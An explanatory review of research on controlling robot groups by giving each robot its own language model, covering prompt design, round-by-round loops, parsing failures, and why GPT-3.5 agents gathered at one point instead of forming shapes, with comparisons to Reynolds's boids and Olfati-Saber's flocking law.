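# Decentralised control of robot groups with one language model per agent

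## Giving each robot its own language model

A group of robots needs a way to decide where each robot goes. Since about 2023, researchers have tried giving each robot its own language model, with no program planning for the whole group. A language model is a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. Software describes each robot's situation in words and numbers, the robot's model continues that text with a move, and the robot makes the move.

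In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) simulated five robots that started at random positions on a flat area and had to form a circle, each 5 units from its closest neighbour. Each robot's model first receives a text with its role (an agent moving in two-dimensional space), the rules (the shape to form, the furthest it may move at once, the distance below which robots may collide) and the coordinates of all five robots. The model must answer in a fixed format, with brief reasoning followed by one pair of coordinates. All five robots move, the program puts their new positions into the next text, and the models answer again. The robots exchange no messages, so each model has to work out what the others will do from their positions alone. The tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old, and more often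 than not it drew the robots together at one point instead of spreading them into a circle.

An agent is one robot or simulated body together with whatever decides its actions, although usage varies. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) counts robots and "LLM agents" separately, because in one of its designs a single model serves all the robots. A round is one cycle in which every agent receives the current state, chooses an action and moves. A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers.

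The kind of decision the model makes also varies. In the circle test, it picks a place. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues, 2025), each agent's model ranks a set of goals, and a standard shortest-path routine finds the path. In the simulated defence game in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), the model influences which task a defender takes up, such as chasing a particular intruder or holding a station. Ordinary control software then recalculates the defender's motion ten times a second.

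### Flocking and formation

The circle test combines two older problems. Flocking means moving as a group while staying close, avoiding collisions and matching speed and direction. The usual definition goes back to computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate birds without scripting every path by hand, and gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in falling order of priority:

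1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Try to match their velocity, meaning both heading and speed.
3. Try to stay close to them.

Collision avoidance uses only the neighbours' positions, and velocity matching uses only their velocities. The two complement each other because a boid that matches its neighbours' velocity is unlikely to hit one of them soon. The tendency to stay close opposes them, and a flock forms when these tendencies balance.

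The word "nearby" is very important here. Reynolds pointed out that migrating herring form schools as long as 17 miles, with millions of fish, so no fish can be attending to all the others. Each animal's effort must stay roughly constant as the group grows. The 1987 simulation lacked that property because its work grew with the square of the number of boids, and the circle test lacks it too. When every agent's prompt lists the position of every other agent, five agents need 20 positions per round in total and fifty agents need 2,450.

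A formation is a required arrangement of agents in space, such as a circle with fixed spacing. Reynolds's boids rules contain no target shape. Li and colleagues named a shape in their prompt and added a reminder of the boids rules. They limited how far an agent could move in a round but did not ask the models to choose velocities, so they measured spacing and not velocity matching.

Tasks of this kind test both geometry and cooperation, and a group can fail at one while succeeding at the other. For example, if five robots must space themselves evenly on a circle with neighbours 5 units apart, they can calculate that each should stand about 4.25 units from the centre. They must still agree on where the centre lies, how far the figure is rotated, and which of the 120 possible assignments of robots to places to use.

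Robots with separate language models can each plan a correct formation and still end up too close together if their plans don't match. In *LLM-Flock* (Li and Zhou, 2025), the centre of the formation is fixed in advance. One sample answer from a model puts three robots at (55.77, 50), (47.11, 55) and (47.11, 45), which is a correct triangle with sides of 10 units around the point (50, 50). Rotating the triangle by a quarter turn gives an equally correct answer, with corners at (50, 55.77), (45, 47.11) and (55, 47.11). If one robot followed the original plan to (55.77, 50) and another followed the rotated plan to (55, 47.11), they would finish 2.99 units apart, which is less than the minimum safe distance of 3 in those experiments.

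### Central, decentralised and hybrid control

A central planner avoids this problem because it chooses the actions of all agents. Under decentralised control, each agent chooses its own action, so agreement has to come from messages, a fixed rule, or luck.

Chen and colleagues set out four ways of arranging the models, and later work still uses their scheme. In the central design, one model reads everything and issues the next action for every robot in a single answer. In the decentralised design, each robot has its own model. The models comment in turn, each receiving what the earlier ones wrote, until one ends the discussion by writing an action for every robot. Only the discussion is decentralised, since one model still writes the whole team's actions. The other two designs are hybrids, in which a central model first proposes a plan. In one, that plan opens the same turn-taking discussion.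 In the other, each robot's model checks its own assigned action and objects if necessary, and the central model plans again until the objections stop. With 2023 models, the checking hybrid succeeded most often and the decentralised design least often.

Other systems are harder to classify. In *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), robots with different bodies tell one another what they can do, propose ways to divide the work, and vote for a leader. If repeated votes produce no clear winner, a separate referee model chooses the leader. The leader's plan guides the team, but each robot picks its own next action based on its observations and the messages it has received. Yu and colleagues call this arrangement decentralised, but specify that the word refers to how decisions are made and not to timing, since the robots go through each phase together.

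### What "decentralised" can mean

"Decentralised" can mean at least three things. Decisions are decentralised if each agent decides for itself. Information is decentralised if each agent acts only on what its own sensors pick up and what others send it. Hardware is decentralised if the robots could carry on with no shared computer and no network connection. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

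Many systems decentralise only the decisions. In the circle test, every prompt contained every position, and all five agents used the same commercial model over the internet. Chen and colleagues state that each model has full knowledge of the environment and of every robot's abilities. Ismayilov and colleagues give each agent the whole map. Their introduction describes conflicts over goals as resolved "centrally", though each agent could apply the rule (the agent with the lowest number wins) alone once all the rankings were known.

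The same research group later removed that rule. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) have each agent in a conflict ask its own copy of one model who should get the goal. The copies receive the same description, costs and payoffs, and only the identity of the answering agent differs. The researchers also switched off the usual randomness in the models' answers. Formally the team has one decision-maker per robot, but that count is debatable because the set-up is close to asking a single model nearly the same question several times. Some of the agreement between agents may come from this similarity.

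Sometimes only an instruction in the prompt limits the information an agent uses. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) rewrote Reynolds's three rules as three prompts, which each boid's software sends separately at every step. The prompts list the other boids and ask the model to consider those within a certain radius. A classical boids program filters out distant neighbours in code, whereas here the model has to do the arithmetic itself and may get it wrong.

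Stricter tests withhold information from the agents. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* that earlier evaluations often allowed global visibility or ample communication. Each of their agents sees only a five-by-five-square area of a grid world and receives short anonymous messages from nearby agents. In the game of Ullah and colleagues, a defender's sensor covers a 60-degree wedge reaching 35 units, and beyond it the defender relies on old sightings and teammates' reports. The restriction is incomplete, since the safety filter that keeps the defenders from colliding uses the true positions of all agents. Li and Zhou restrict information only partly. Their robots receive the positions of neighbours within 15 units on a field 100 units square, but every prompt also includes the team's size and the centre of the formation.

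Decentralised machinery is the rarest of the three. Every step in Li and Zhou's system needs a call to a model in the cloud, which can take more than 10 seconds, and their real drones flew in a room fitted with a motion-capture system to track them. In *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) make the fullest case for doing without such support, arguing that a swarm is autonomous only if the models run on the robots themselves. Robots underwater, in mines or in space may have no outside infrastructure to call. They acknowledge that their own demonstrations did not meet this standard, because each simulated robot connected to an external GPT-4o, which stood in for the on-board models they expected later. They also tried a very small model, TinyLlama, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and got 10 to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 60-token answer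 would take five or six seconds.

Two later projects aimed to run on the robots' own computers. Yu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with four billion parameters, for their particular tasks, and consider that size promising for the limited computers that robots carry. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) assumes that large language models need too much computing power for practical robots, and instead puts a tiny neural network on board that follows a command given in ordinary language. This achieves real-time control without a central computer, though it departs somewhat from the design in which each robot consults its own language model.

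### The hoped-for advantages

People who build these systems hope for several benefits. Prompts could be shorter, because each agent's model needs only that agent's surroundings and recent history, while a central model needs the whole team's. Yu and colleagues argue that a central model's prompt grows with the number of robots, and that the model then often misses important information. Private information could stay on the robot that gathered it, which Strobel and colleagues connect with European data-protection law. The models could work in parallel, so a larger team need not wait longer for its next move. Losing any one component would not stop the whole team. People without training in robotics, such as the first responders, biologists and inspectors Li and Zhou have in mind, could direct a team in plain language.

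These hoped-for benefits depend on different kinds of decentralisation. Working in parallel requires only that each agent makes its own decision. Short prompts depend on leaving information out. A robot that sends its observations to a company's server has not kept them private, whoever makes the decision, and robots that consult the same server share a point of failure. Plain-language instruction requires no decentralisation, and a central language model offers it equally. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Li, An and colleagues (2025), describes a system in which an operator says that three dinner plates have to go in the trash, without naming a robot, and a central model divides the job among three robots.

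## The prompt and the round-by-round loop

In the circle test, the plain-language prompt consists of four short templates with blanks that software fills with numbers. Li and colleagues published all four.

| Template | What it tells the model | When the software sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent role | It is an agent moving in two-dimensional space. | First round |
| Game description | It must form a flock of a given shape with the other agents, keeping the boids rules in mind. The blanks hold its own position, the others' positions, the furthest it may move in a round, the shape, and the distance below which agents may collide. | First round |
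| Round description | It has moved to a new position, and so have the others. It should consider how well its last move worked and choose again within the speed limit. | Every later round |
| Output format | It must give brief reasoning, then one pair of coordinates with two decimal places and nothing else. | With the first request; the paper does not specify whether later rounds repeat it |

The role sentence establishes little except that the answer will be a point in a plane. The game description contains the goal, the limits and the data. It also includes an instruction to consider the other agents' velocities and how they might behave, although the software supplies only positions. A model can estimate an agent's velocity only from the second round onwards, by subtracting the agent's previous position from its current one.

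That calculation requires memory, and a language model keeps none between calls, so the software resends the earlier exchange with each new message. Every later call therefore includes the rules, even though the software wrote them only once. Without this history, the round description would be useless, because it contains neither the shape nor the collision distance.

The output format lets a program parse each answer by finding the label "Position:" and reading the two numbers after it. The format also puts the reasoning before the coordinates. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the reasoning can inform the coordinates.

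### What the prompt leaves out

The four templates don't specify which agent takes which place. The prompt gives no centre or orientation for the circle, and it doesn't number the agents, so they can't use a rule such as "the lowest number chooses first". They all receive the same five positions, so they could still put themselves in the same order by each ranking the positions from left to right, but the prompt doesn't suggest this or any other method.

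The printed game description also has no blank for the desired spacing, although Li and colleagues report telling the agents to keep 5 units from their closest neighbour. A collision distance can't replace the desired spacing, because it sets only a minimum and so permits a circle of any larger size.

Some of these gaps are deliberate, because Li and colleagues wanted to give the models minimal information and rely on their reasoning. They left out the choice of velocity partly for the same reason and partly because having the models choose a second quantity would have made their decisions harder to interpret. The result is a fair test of what a model can work out unaided, but a weaker guide to what it could do with fuller instructions.

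Two members of the team, Li and Zhou, later built a system with those fuller instructions. A standing message at the start of the mission gives the shape, its centre, the desired spacing, the safe distance, the speed limit and the radio range. Each round's message then gives the agent its own destination, so the model only has to choose the next step towards it. Because this prompt leaves much less to the model, success with it is weaker evidence that models can work out a formation on their own.

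### Where the design came from

The 2024 prompt is based on a simpler one from *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* by Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared four ways of arranging the models. In the earlier task, two or more agents start at random numbers between 0 and 100 on a line and must all gather at one number. The first message gives an agent its own position and the others', and the agent must reply with its reasoning followed by a position. Later messages give everyone's current position, and the agent must reply with its next move.

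In one exchange, an agent at position 39 learned that the other agent was at 87. It reasoned that it should move towards the other agent and chose 40. From the next message, it learned that it was at 40 and the other agent had moved to 60.

Li and colleagues kept this structure, the answer format and the same version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, but added a second dimension, a shape, a speed limit and a collision distance. Chen, Ji and colleagues had asked for reasoning first because earlier research on "chain of thought" prompting suggested that models make fewer basic errors when they write out their steps. The reasoning also let the researchers see which strategy an agent was following. They did not suggest a strategy, because in harder tasks the people writing the prompt may not know a good one.

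In their version, the researchers could also add a sentence to the role that gave an agent a stubborn or suggestible personality. They could hide some agents from others with a connectivity matrix, a table of ones and zeros that specified whose positions each agent received.

Both tasks use the same prompt, but agents can gather by all giving the same answer, whereas to form a circle they must give different answers despite running the same model on almost the same text. Success at gathering is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will work for formations. In the circle test, most groups gathered instead of forming a circle.

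### What other prompts show, remember and allow

Other designers made different choices about what an agent sees, what it remembers and whether it can speak. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, gave a language model to each of two or three robots working at the same table, on jobs such as making a sandwich or packing groceries. Their prompt has six parts:

1. the task;
2. the conversation and actions of earlier rounds;
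3. the robot's own abilities and limits;
4. instructions for replying to the others and formatting the answer;
5. what this robot currently observes, with the conversation so far;
6. the reasons why the last plan failed, if it did.

The prompt needs the third part because the robots differ. In the sandwich task, each robot can reach only its own side of the table and sees only the food there and on the cutting board, so the robots have to ask each other what is available. The prompt also gives each robot a name and tells the model never to forget it, which is sensible because several speakers share one transcript.

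When Mandi and colleagues removed the history, success at sweeping a floor fell from 95% to zero, but success at arranging a cabinet rose from 75% to 100%. Those figures come from 20 runs per task with GPT-4 in 2023. The sixth part also differs from the circle test, in which Li and colleagues asked the model to judge its own last move. Here, software checks the plan and reports what was wrong with it.

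The agents of Ruan and colleagues receive much less. Every round, the software rewrites the whole prompt, including the physics of the grid world, in which an agent weighs 1 and can push with a force of 2. The prompt shows the five-by-five area around the agent in text characters, with Y for the agent itself, numbers for the others, W for walls and dots for empty squares. It also includes the agent's views and actions from only the last five rounds. An agent may broadcast a message of up to 120 characters to the agents in its view.

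Including a memory in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In the filled-in example that Ruan and colleagues print, an agent chose to go up in five consecutive rounds. Four of the five accompanying messages announced a move to the same square, which the agent's analysis lists as occupied.

The prompt needs no coordinates for some decisions, such as which robot should do which job, because the robots' abilities matter more than their exact positions. *D-VLC* (2026) describes a system for teams of different robots that divide up household jobs. At this stage, each robot's model receives its own identifier, the overall task, a list of what every robot can sense and do, and the discussion so far. The software writes all this in JSON, a standard notation that gives each piece of data a named field.

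### One round, worked through

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must form a triangle with sides of 5 units. Each can move at most 3 units per round, and they must stay at least 3 units apart. This example uses invented numbers and the prompt from Li and colleagues, with the desired spacing added.

Agent A starts at (0, 0), B at (8, 0) and C at (4, 9). The first prompt to A gives its role, the rules, its own position and the other agents' positions as the list [[8.00, 0.00], [4.00, 9.00]]. B and C receive the same prompt with the positions rearranged.

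A's model might calculate that B is 8 units away, 3 more than it should be, and that A should move 3 units towards B. It ends its answer with "Position: [3.00, 0.00]". B's model does the same calculation and moves B 3 units towards A, to (5, 0). C's model calculates that the third corner should be 4.33 units above the midpoint between A and B, and gives (4, 4.33).

The software finds the label in each answer, reads the coordinates and measures the move. If the move is longer than 3 units, the software shortens it to 3 units and keeps its direction. This rule is an addition for the example, since Li and colleagues state the speed limit in the prompt but do not describe checking whether moves obey it.

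| Agent | Start | Position in the answer | Length of the move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| B | (8, 0) | (5, 0) | 3 | (5, 0) |
| C | (4, 9) | (4, 4.33) | 4.67, shortened to 3 | (4, 6) |

All three agents then move at once. A and B each chose a move that would have been exactly right if the other had stayed still. Because both moved, they finish 2 units apart, which is too close for the triangle and within the collision distance. C is 6.08 units from each of them.

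The next text to A gives A's new position, (3, 0), and the positions of the others, (5, 0) and (4, 6). It includes an instruction to consider how well the strategy worked and choose again. C's text gives C's position as (4, 6) but doesn't mention that the software shortened the move. C's model can detect this only by comparing the new position with its previous answer.

If A and B apply the same reasoning again, each will find the other 3 units too close and back away by 3 units. That returns them to (0, 0) and (8, 0), and they could alternate between gaps of 8 and 2 units forever. If each had corrected half of the error in the first round by moving 1.5 units, the gap would have been 5 units. To work this out, a model must predict that the other agent will react too.

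### Acting at once or taking turns

The same three agents would do better by taking turns. A moves to (3, 0). B reads this before answering, sees that it is 5 units from A, and stays at (8, 0). C then aims for (5.5, 4.33), which is more than one move away. It can complete the triangle in the next round if the others stay where they are.

Chen, Ji and colleagues observed the oscillation. Two agents each chose the other's current position as their own next position, so they swapped places round after round without meeting. If one had waited to read the other's answer, they could have met in one round.

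Decisions are simultaneous if every model answers from the same snapshot, even when the software calls the models one after another. In the defence game of Ullah and colleagues, the software freezes all the intruders' observations before it makes the first call. Ruan and colleagues update their grid world only after every agent has committed to an action. Their agents can send messages, but a message arrives one round later, so an agent can announce its move but no other agent can respond before the move happens.

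In Mandi and colleagues' system, the models discuss a plan before the robots act. The models reply in turn, and each reply ends by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan for all the robots. A model may propose a final plan only after every robot's model has replied at least once. In *D-VLC*, a leader's model proposes how to divide the work, and the followers' models review the proposal.

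Turn-taking lets the models settle conflicts before anyone moves, but it also lets mistakes spread from one model to the next. In one of Mandi and colleagues' dialogues, a robot named Alice wrongly announced that the task was complete. The other two agreed, congratulated the team and waited for several rounds. Mistakes can also spread without conversation. In the gathering task, one agent mistook 81 for the next position of all the others and moved towards it, and the rest gradually followed. Turn-taking also takes longer, since each model has to wait for the previous answer.

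Sinishaw and colleagues chose a limited form of simultaneous decision. Agents that disagree about a goal answer separately once more, and then the software picks a winner at random. In the prompt, the researchers also tell each model that the others are identical models deciding independently. This is more specific than the request in the circle test to consider how other agents might behave.

### When the software cannot read the answer

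Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger of their two models, but about 80% of its runs failed. It gave longer explanations and often ignored the required format, so the software could not record its moves. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed in about 5% of runs, so Li and colleagues used it for all the reported tests. Their findings on spatial reasoning therefore concern the weaker model. The 80% failure rate does not measure how well GPT-4-Turbo could place robots in a circle.

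Even a small rate of unreadable answers can make most runs fail. Five agents acting for 25 rounds must give 125 readable answers. If one unreadable answer ends the run and errors are independent, a model that breaks the format in only 1.3% of its answers will fail 80% of its runs. To fail only 5% of runs, it could break the format in only about 0.04% of its answers. Li and colleagues don't specify whether a single bad answer ended a run, so these percentages illustrate how errors accumulate and are not estimates for the two models.

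One way later designers made bad answers rarer was to ask for JSON. Li and Zhou request an object with one field for the position and another for the reasoning, so that software can read the answer without searching through prose. Ullah and colleagues go further and impose a strict schema, which specifies the fields an answer must contain and the kind of value each may hold.

The order of the fields still matters, because an explanation written after the coordinates can't improve them. Ullah and colleagues put the reasoning first, but Li and Zhou's template puts the position first. This flaw may do little harm in practice, because their sample answers contain some prose reasoning before the JSON, and several of the models they tested reason at length before answering.

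Designers also made bad answers less costly by deciding in advance what the software should do with them. In Li and Zhou's system, a robot whose model gives an invalid position stays where it is for that round. In the defence game the default depends on the role:

- A defender that bids for tasks loses only the invalid parts of its model's answer, and if the call fails altogether, the standard bids stand.
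- When a central commander's model gives a defender an invalid or duplicate task, that defender goes to its own station.
- An intruder keeps its last decision if that is still possible, and otherwise attacks.

These measures almost eliminated the problem. In the main study by Ullah and colleagues, all 160,788 calls to a low-cost 2026 model eventually returned an answer, with 43 retries in total. A defender had to fall back to its station in only 7 of the 10,657 decision rounds led by a commander.

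A default action limits the damage from an invalid answer to one turn instead of the whole run, but it can also hide the error. A robot that stands still because its model's answer was unreadable looks the same as one instructed to wait. Ullah and colleagues log the invalid parts they discard, so they can tell the two cases apart afterwards.

Mandi and colleagues sent the error back to the models before resorting to a default action. Their software checks, in order, whether it can parse the plan, whether the actions obey the rules of the task, whether each arm can reach its target, and whether the arms would collide. If a check fails, the software adds the reason to every robot's prompt and the discussion starts again. After a set number of failed attempts, the round ends and no robot moves.

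This order separates unreadable answers from readable but bad ones, which are often both called "invalid". A readable position can still send a robot into its neighbour, as with A and B in the worked round. Strict formats remove only the unreadable answers.

### How the text grows with the group

Stating every agent's position in every prompt also means more text to process as the group grows. With *n* agents, the software writes *n*² positions per round.

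If a pair of coordinates takes about 10 tokens, each prompt in a group of fifty contains some 500 tokens of positions, which is little for a current model. The fifty prompts together contain 25,000. A central planner would read the positions once, in 500 tokens. When every agent knows every position, the decentralised design therefore uses *n* times as much text about positions as the central one.

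The history adds to what the agents must read. If the software resends the full exchange every time, the call in round 10 contains ten sets of positions. Over 25 rounds, five agents would read 8,125 positions in total, compared with 625 if each call contained only the latest set. Discussion also adds reading. If each agent speaks once and reads everything said before its turn, five agents read 10 earlier remarks in total, and fifty read 1,225.

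Limiting what each agent sees keeps prompts from growing with the team only if the limit applies to the whole prompt. Li and Zhou's robots receive the positions of neighbours within radio range, so the length of that part depends on how crowded the area is, not on the size of the team. But every round's message also includes the robot's current plan for the formation, which lists a place for each of the *n* robots, so the total text across all robots still grows with *n*².

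The prompts of Ruan and colleagues do not grow this way. A five-by-five view has 25 squares however many agents there are, and five rounds of remembered views have 125. At most 24 other agents fit into the view, so an agent receives no more than 24 messages per round, or 2,880 characters. The views and messages in each prompt therefore have a fixed maximum size, and doubling the number of agents at most doubles that maximum for the whole group.

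## Why agents told to keep their distance gather at one point

After most groups in the circle test gathered at one point, Li and colleagues simplified the task in stages. They removed the complicated shape, then all but two of the agents, and finally one agent's ability to move. All the results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they don't show what current language models can do. They are still worth examining because the agents made two separate mistakes, one about what the task required and one about where the agents were.

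### Four tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo

Li and colleagues ran each test ten times from random starting positions. To score a run, they measured the gap between each agent and its nearest neighbour, compared it with the desired gap, and averaged the differences:

error = (1/*n*) × Σ |*g*ᵢ − *s*|

Here *n* is the number of agents, *g*ᵢ is the distance from agent *i* to its nearest neighbour, and *s* is the desired spacing. The target was an error of 0.2 units. If agents that should stand 5 units apart collapse to a point, the error is 5 units, because every *g*ᵢ is zero.

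| Agents | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five, all moving | Form a circle, a V-shape or a lattice (an arrangement in which all neighbours are the same distance apart) | Nearly 60% of runs ended with the agents gathered at one point |
| Three, all moving | Stay 5 units from each neighbour | The agents gathered, and the error did not fall to the target |
| Two, both moving | Stay 10 units apart | Some pairs met, and others moved away from each other |
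| Two, one fixed | Stay 10 units apart | The moving agent drifted further away |

The 60% figure is rough. Ten runs can't produce a rate just below 60%, so Li and colleagues must have rounded it or pooled the runs for several shapes. If six of ten runs collapsed, the model's true collapse rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The other runs seem to have failed too, since Li and colleagues describe meeting at a single point as the only thing the models did successfully.

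### Reading a circle as its centre

Li and colleagues examined the written reasoning of one agent, Agent 4, in one of the circle runs. Its model interpreted the instruction to form a circle as an instruction to move to a place equidistant from all the other agents. The agents were supposed to stand on the edge of the circle, equally far from its centre. The other agents' reasoning was much the same, so all five headed for the middle.

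The model can't have applied even this mistaken idea exactly. Three points that are not in a line have only one point equidistant from them, and a fourth point placed at random will almost never be the same distance from it. Agent 4 had four other agents to consider, so it could only aim for a rough middle.

The model seems to have tended to move towards the middle of a group more generally, so misreading the word "circle" is also too narrow an explanation. Groups gathered when the prompt asked for a V-shape or a lattice, and nobody would describe a V as a place equidistant from everyone. Groups of three gathered too, although they had no complicated shape to interpret, since three agents that each keep 5 units from the other two automatically form a triangle.

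### How averaging brings a group together

That habit had already appeared in Chen, Ji and colleagues' gathering task, which used the same model. An agent most often moved to the average of all the current positions, but sometimes it left its own position out of the average.

Suppose *n* agents stand on a line at positions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with mean *m*. If every agent moves to *m*, they all meet after one round.

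If every agent instead moves to the average of the others, agent *i* subtracts its own position from the total, *nm*, and divides by the number of agents left:

new position = (*nm* − *x*ᵢ) / (*n* − 1)

Subtracting *m* from both sides gives the agent's new offset from the mean:

new offset = −(*x*ᵢ − *m*) / (*n* − 1)

Each round therefore multiplies every offset by −1/(*n* − 1). The minus sign means each agent jumps to the other side of the mean. The mean stays where it was, because the offsets still add up to zero.

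With two agents, the multiplier is −1, so they swap places forever. With three agents, the offsets halve each round, and with five they shrink to a quarter. For example, if five agents start at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the mean is 40. The agent at 0 moves to 50, then to 37.5, then to 40.625. After three rounds, the group's spread has shrunk from 80 units to 1.25.

The same calculation works in two dimensions, because the agents can average the two coordinates separately. A speed limit delays the meeting but doesn't prevent it, since every agent still moves towards the middle.

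Averaging explains the collapse in the circle test well. Both versions leave the mean unchanged, so a group that averages should meet at the mean of its starting positions, which is where Li and colleagues found their agents typically converged. The prompt may have encouraged averaging, since it told the agents to coordinate and mentioned the boids rules, one of which is to stay close. This is an inference, because nobody varied the prompt's wording to find out which part caused the gathering.

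If this explanation is right, gathering at one point is poor evidence that a model can't understand coordinates. To aim for the middle, an agent has to read several pairs of numbers and combine them roughly correctly. Agents that misread the numbers at random would scatter rather than gather.

Chen, Ji and colleagues checked where groups finished in 2,400 runs, with two, four, six or eight agents and two settings for the randomness of the model's answers. In most runs, the final position was close to the starting average, and it varied less in larger groups. They suggest that additional agents reduce the effect of hallucinations (false statements by the model). Averaging alone may be enough to explain this, because with eight agents, one agent's mistake shifts the average by only an eighth of its size, whether or not another agent notices it.

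### Stubborn agents, missing links and copied mistakes

Averaging also makes a group easy to lead. Chen, Ji and colleagues tested this with two agent personalities, stubborn and suggestible. Their prompts told stubborn agents to prefer staying where they were and suggestible agents to prefer moving to another agent's position.

A suggestible agent paired with a stubborn one gradually joined it. Two suggestible agents tended to swap places repeatedly. Two stubborn agents each waited for the other to come, although sometimes one slowly gave way. In groups of ten, suggestible agents usually gathered, because they tended to choose the place where most of the others already stood. Several stubborn agents could split a group of ten into two clusters that never merged. The personality sentences did not always work, and occasionally an agent helped the group gather by acting against its instructions.

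Under the averaging rule, a stubborn agent draws the others towards it. Suppose one agent never moves and the other *n* − 1 have already met somewhere else. If they keep moving to the average of the whole group, each round multiplies their distance from the stubborn agent by (*n* − 1)/*n*. In a group of five, the distance falls by one-fifth per round, so only about 11% remains after ten rounds. The agent that mistakenly moved towards 81 had the same effect, and a robot with a jammed wheel would too if its teammates used averaging.

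Who sees whom can also determine which agent leads. Three agents that all saw one another gathered quickly. When two of the three could not see each other, the group still gathered, but more slowly. Chen, Ji and colleagues then made some of the links one-way, and the agent with the least information had the most influence. When agents 2 and 3 saw agent 1 but agent 1 saw nobody, both moved to agent 1's position. In a chain, where agent 3 saw only agent 1 and agent 2 saw only agent 3, the group also ended at agent 1's position but took longer.

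Chen, Ji and colleagues concluded that the existing mathematics of averaging could help researchers understand groups of language models. Two later papers cast doubt on how far this extends. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents discussed topics such as bitcoin in 315 experiments, with prompts that specified how much weight to give their own opinions. The agents reached agreement, and the researchers compared the outcome with the DeGroot model, the classical theory in which each agent repeatedly takes a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. When they sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the theory predicted the right category 32% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

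*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) challenges the classical model more broadly. Its agents state how probable they think a fixed claim is. In the classical model, the weight an agent gives to a message depends only on the links in the network, not on the message's content or wording. Language models respond to both, so there is little reason to expect this assumption to hold for them.

Both papers are about opinions, which agents can support with arguments. Agents have nothing to argue about with a bare coordinate, so averaging may describe how they choose positions better than it describes how they debate bitcoin. Even so, the results with three agents and one old model are weak evidence of how the shape of a network will affect newer models.

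### What a classical controller does differently

Collapse was a familiar problem before anyone put language models in charge of robots. Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, names it as one of two well-known pitfalls of flocking. The other is fragmentation, in which the flock breaks into separate groups. Olfati-Saber's control law calculates each agent's acceleration, *u*ᵢ, by adding three terms:

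*u*ᵢ = distance term + velocity term + navigation term

- **Distance term:** Σ φ(‖*q*ⱼ − *q*ᵢ‖) *n*ᵢⱼ. Here *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ are the positions of agent *i* and a neighbour *j*, and *n*ᵢⱼ points from *i* towards *j*. The function φ is negative when the two are too close, so it pushes agent *i* away. It is zero at the desired distance and positive beyond it, so it pulls agent *i* back. It fades to zero at the edge of a fixed range.
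- **Velocity term:** Σ *a*ᵢⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ). Here *p* is velocity, and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on distance. This term brings the agent's velocity closer to that of its neighbours.
- **Navigation term:** −*c*₁(*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵣ) − *c*₂(*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵣ). Here *q*ᵣ and *p*ᵣ are the position and velocity of a reference point that represents the group's goal, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. This term draws the agent towards the reference point and matches its velocity.

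The full formula uses a slightly altered distance inside φ, because ordinary distance cannot be differentiated at zero. φ is also set so that its strongest push is at least as strong as its strongest pull. As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, the distance term covers two of Reynolds's three rules, collision avoidance and cohesion.

Olfati-Saber proved that a group with the navigation term stays together and that its agents' velocities eventually match. Without the term, a group of more than about ten agents usually fragments.

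The proof that agents won't collide uses a quantity similar to energy, which is higher when the gaps between agents are wrong, the agents are spread out or their velocities differ. Under the control law, this energy can only fall. Two agents at the same point would by themselves contribute at least a certain amount, so if the whole group starts with less than that, no two agents can ever reach the same point. A group that starts with more energy doesn't have this guarantee, though the theorem still limits how many pairs can collide.

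The velocity term, which Olfati-Saber calls a consensus term, is itself a kind of averaging. Flocking requires agents to agree on velocity while keeping different positions, but the GPT-3.5 groups seem to have averaged their positions, with nothing to push the agents apart.

The control law might have failed the circle test. It produces correct spacing, but so do many arrangements, including a regular pentagon and a patch of triangular grid, and the law has no rule that favours the pentagon. It is better than the language models at keeping agents apart, and it needs little information to do so. In one of Olfati-Saber's examples, 100 agents keep about 7 units apart while each responds only to neighbours within 8.4 units.

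Rahman and colleagues' three prompts follow this division into terms. For one prompt, the model must produce only a force that keeps the boid apart from others, so it can't satisfy the prompt by moving the boid to the middle.

### Mistaking left for right

The second mistake in the tests by Li and colleagues was moving in the wrong direction. In one run, a fixed agent stood at (17.04, 15.4). By round 6, the moving agent was at (−16.96, 15.4), 34 units away instead of 10. The nearest correct position was (7.04, 15.4), 24 units to its right. A speed limit might have spread the move over several rounds, but the agent clearly needed to go right.

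The model's reasoning instead placed the fixed agent on the left. Li and colleagues write that the model decided to move right to get further from the fixed agent. This can only describe the move's intended effect, because moving right from that position would bring the two agents closer together. In the following rounds, the agent switched back and forth between positions.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model overlooked the minus sign. This could explain why its answer was to move away. Without the sign, the moving agent would be at 16.96, only 0.08 units from the fixed agent and much too close. But the fixed agent would still be on the right, so the missing sign doesn't explain why the model placed it on the left.

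This run helps to separate poor geometry from poor coordination. In the worked round, agents A and B went wrong because both moved. Here one agent was fixed, so the moving agent had nobody else's decisions to predict, but the model still got the subtraction wrong.

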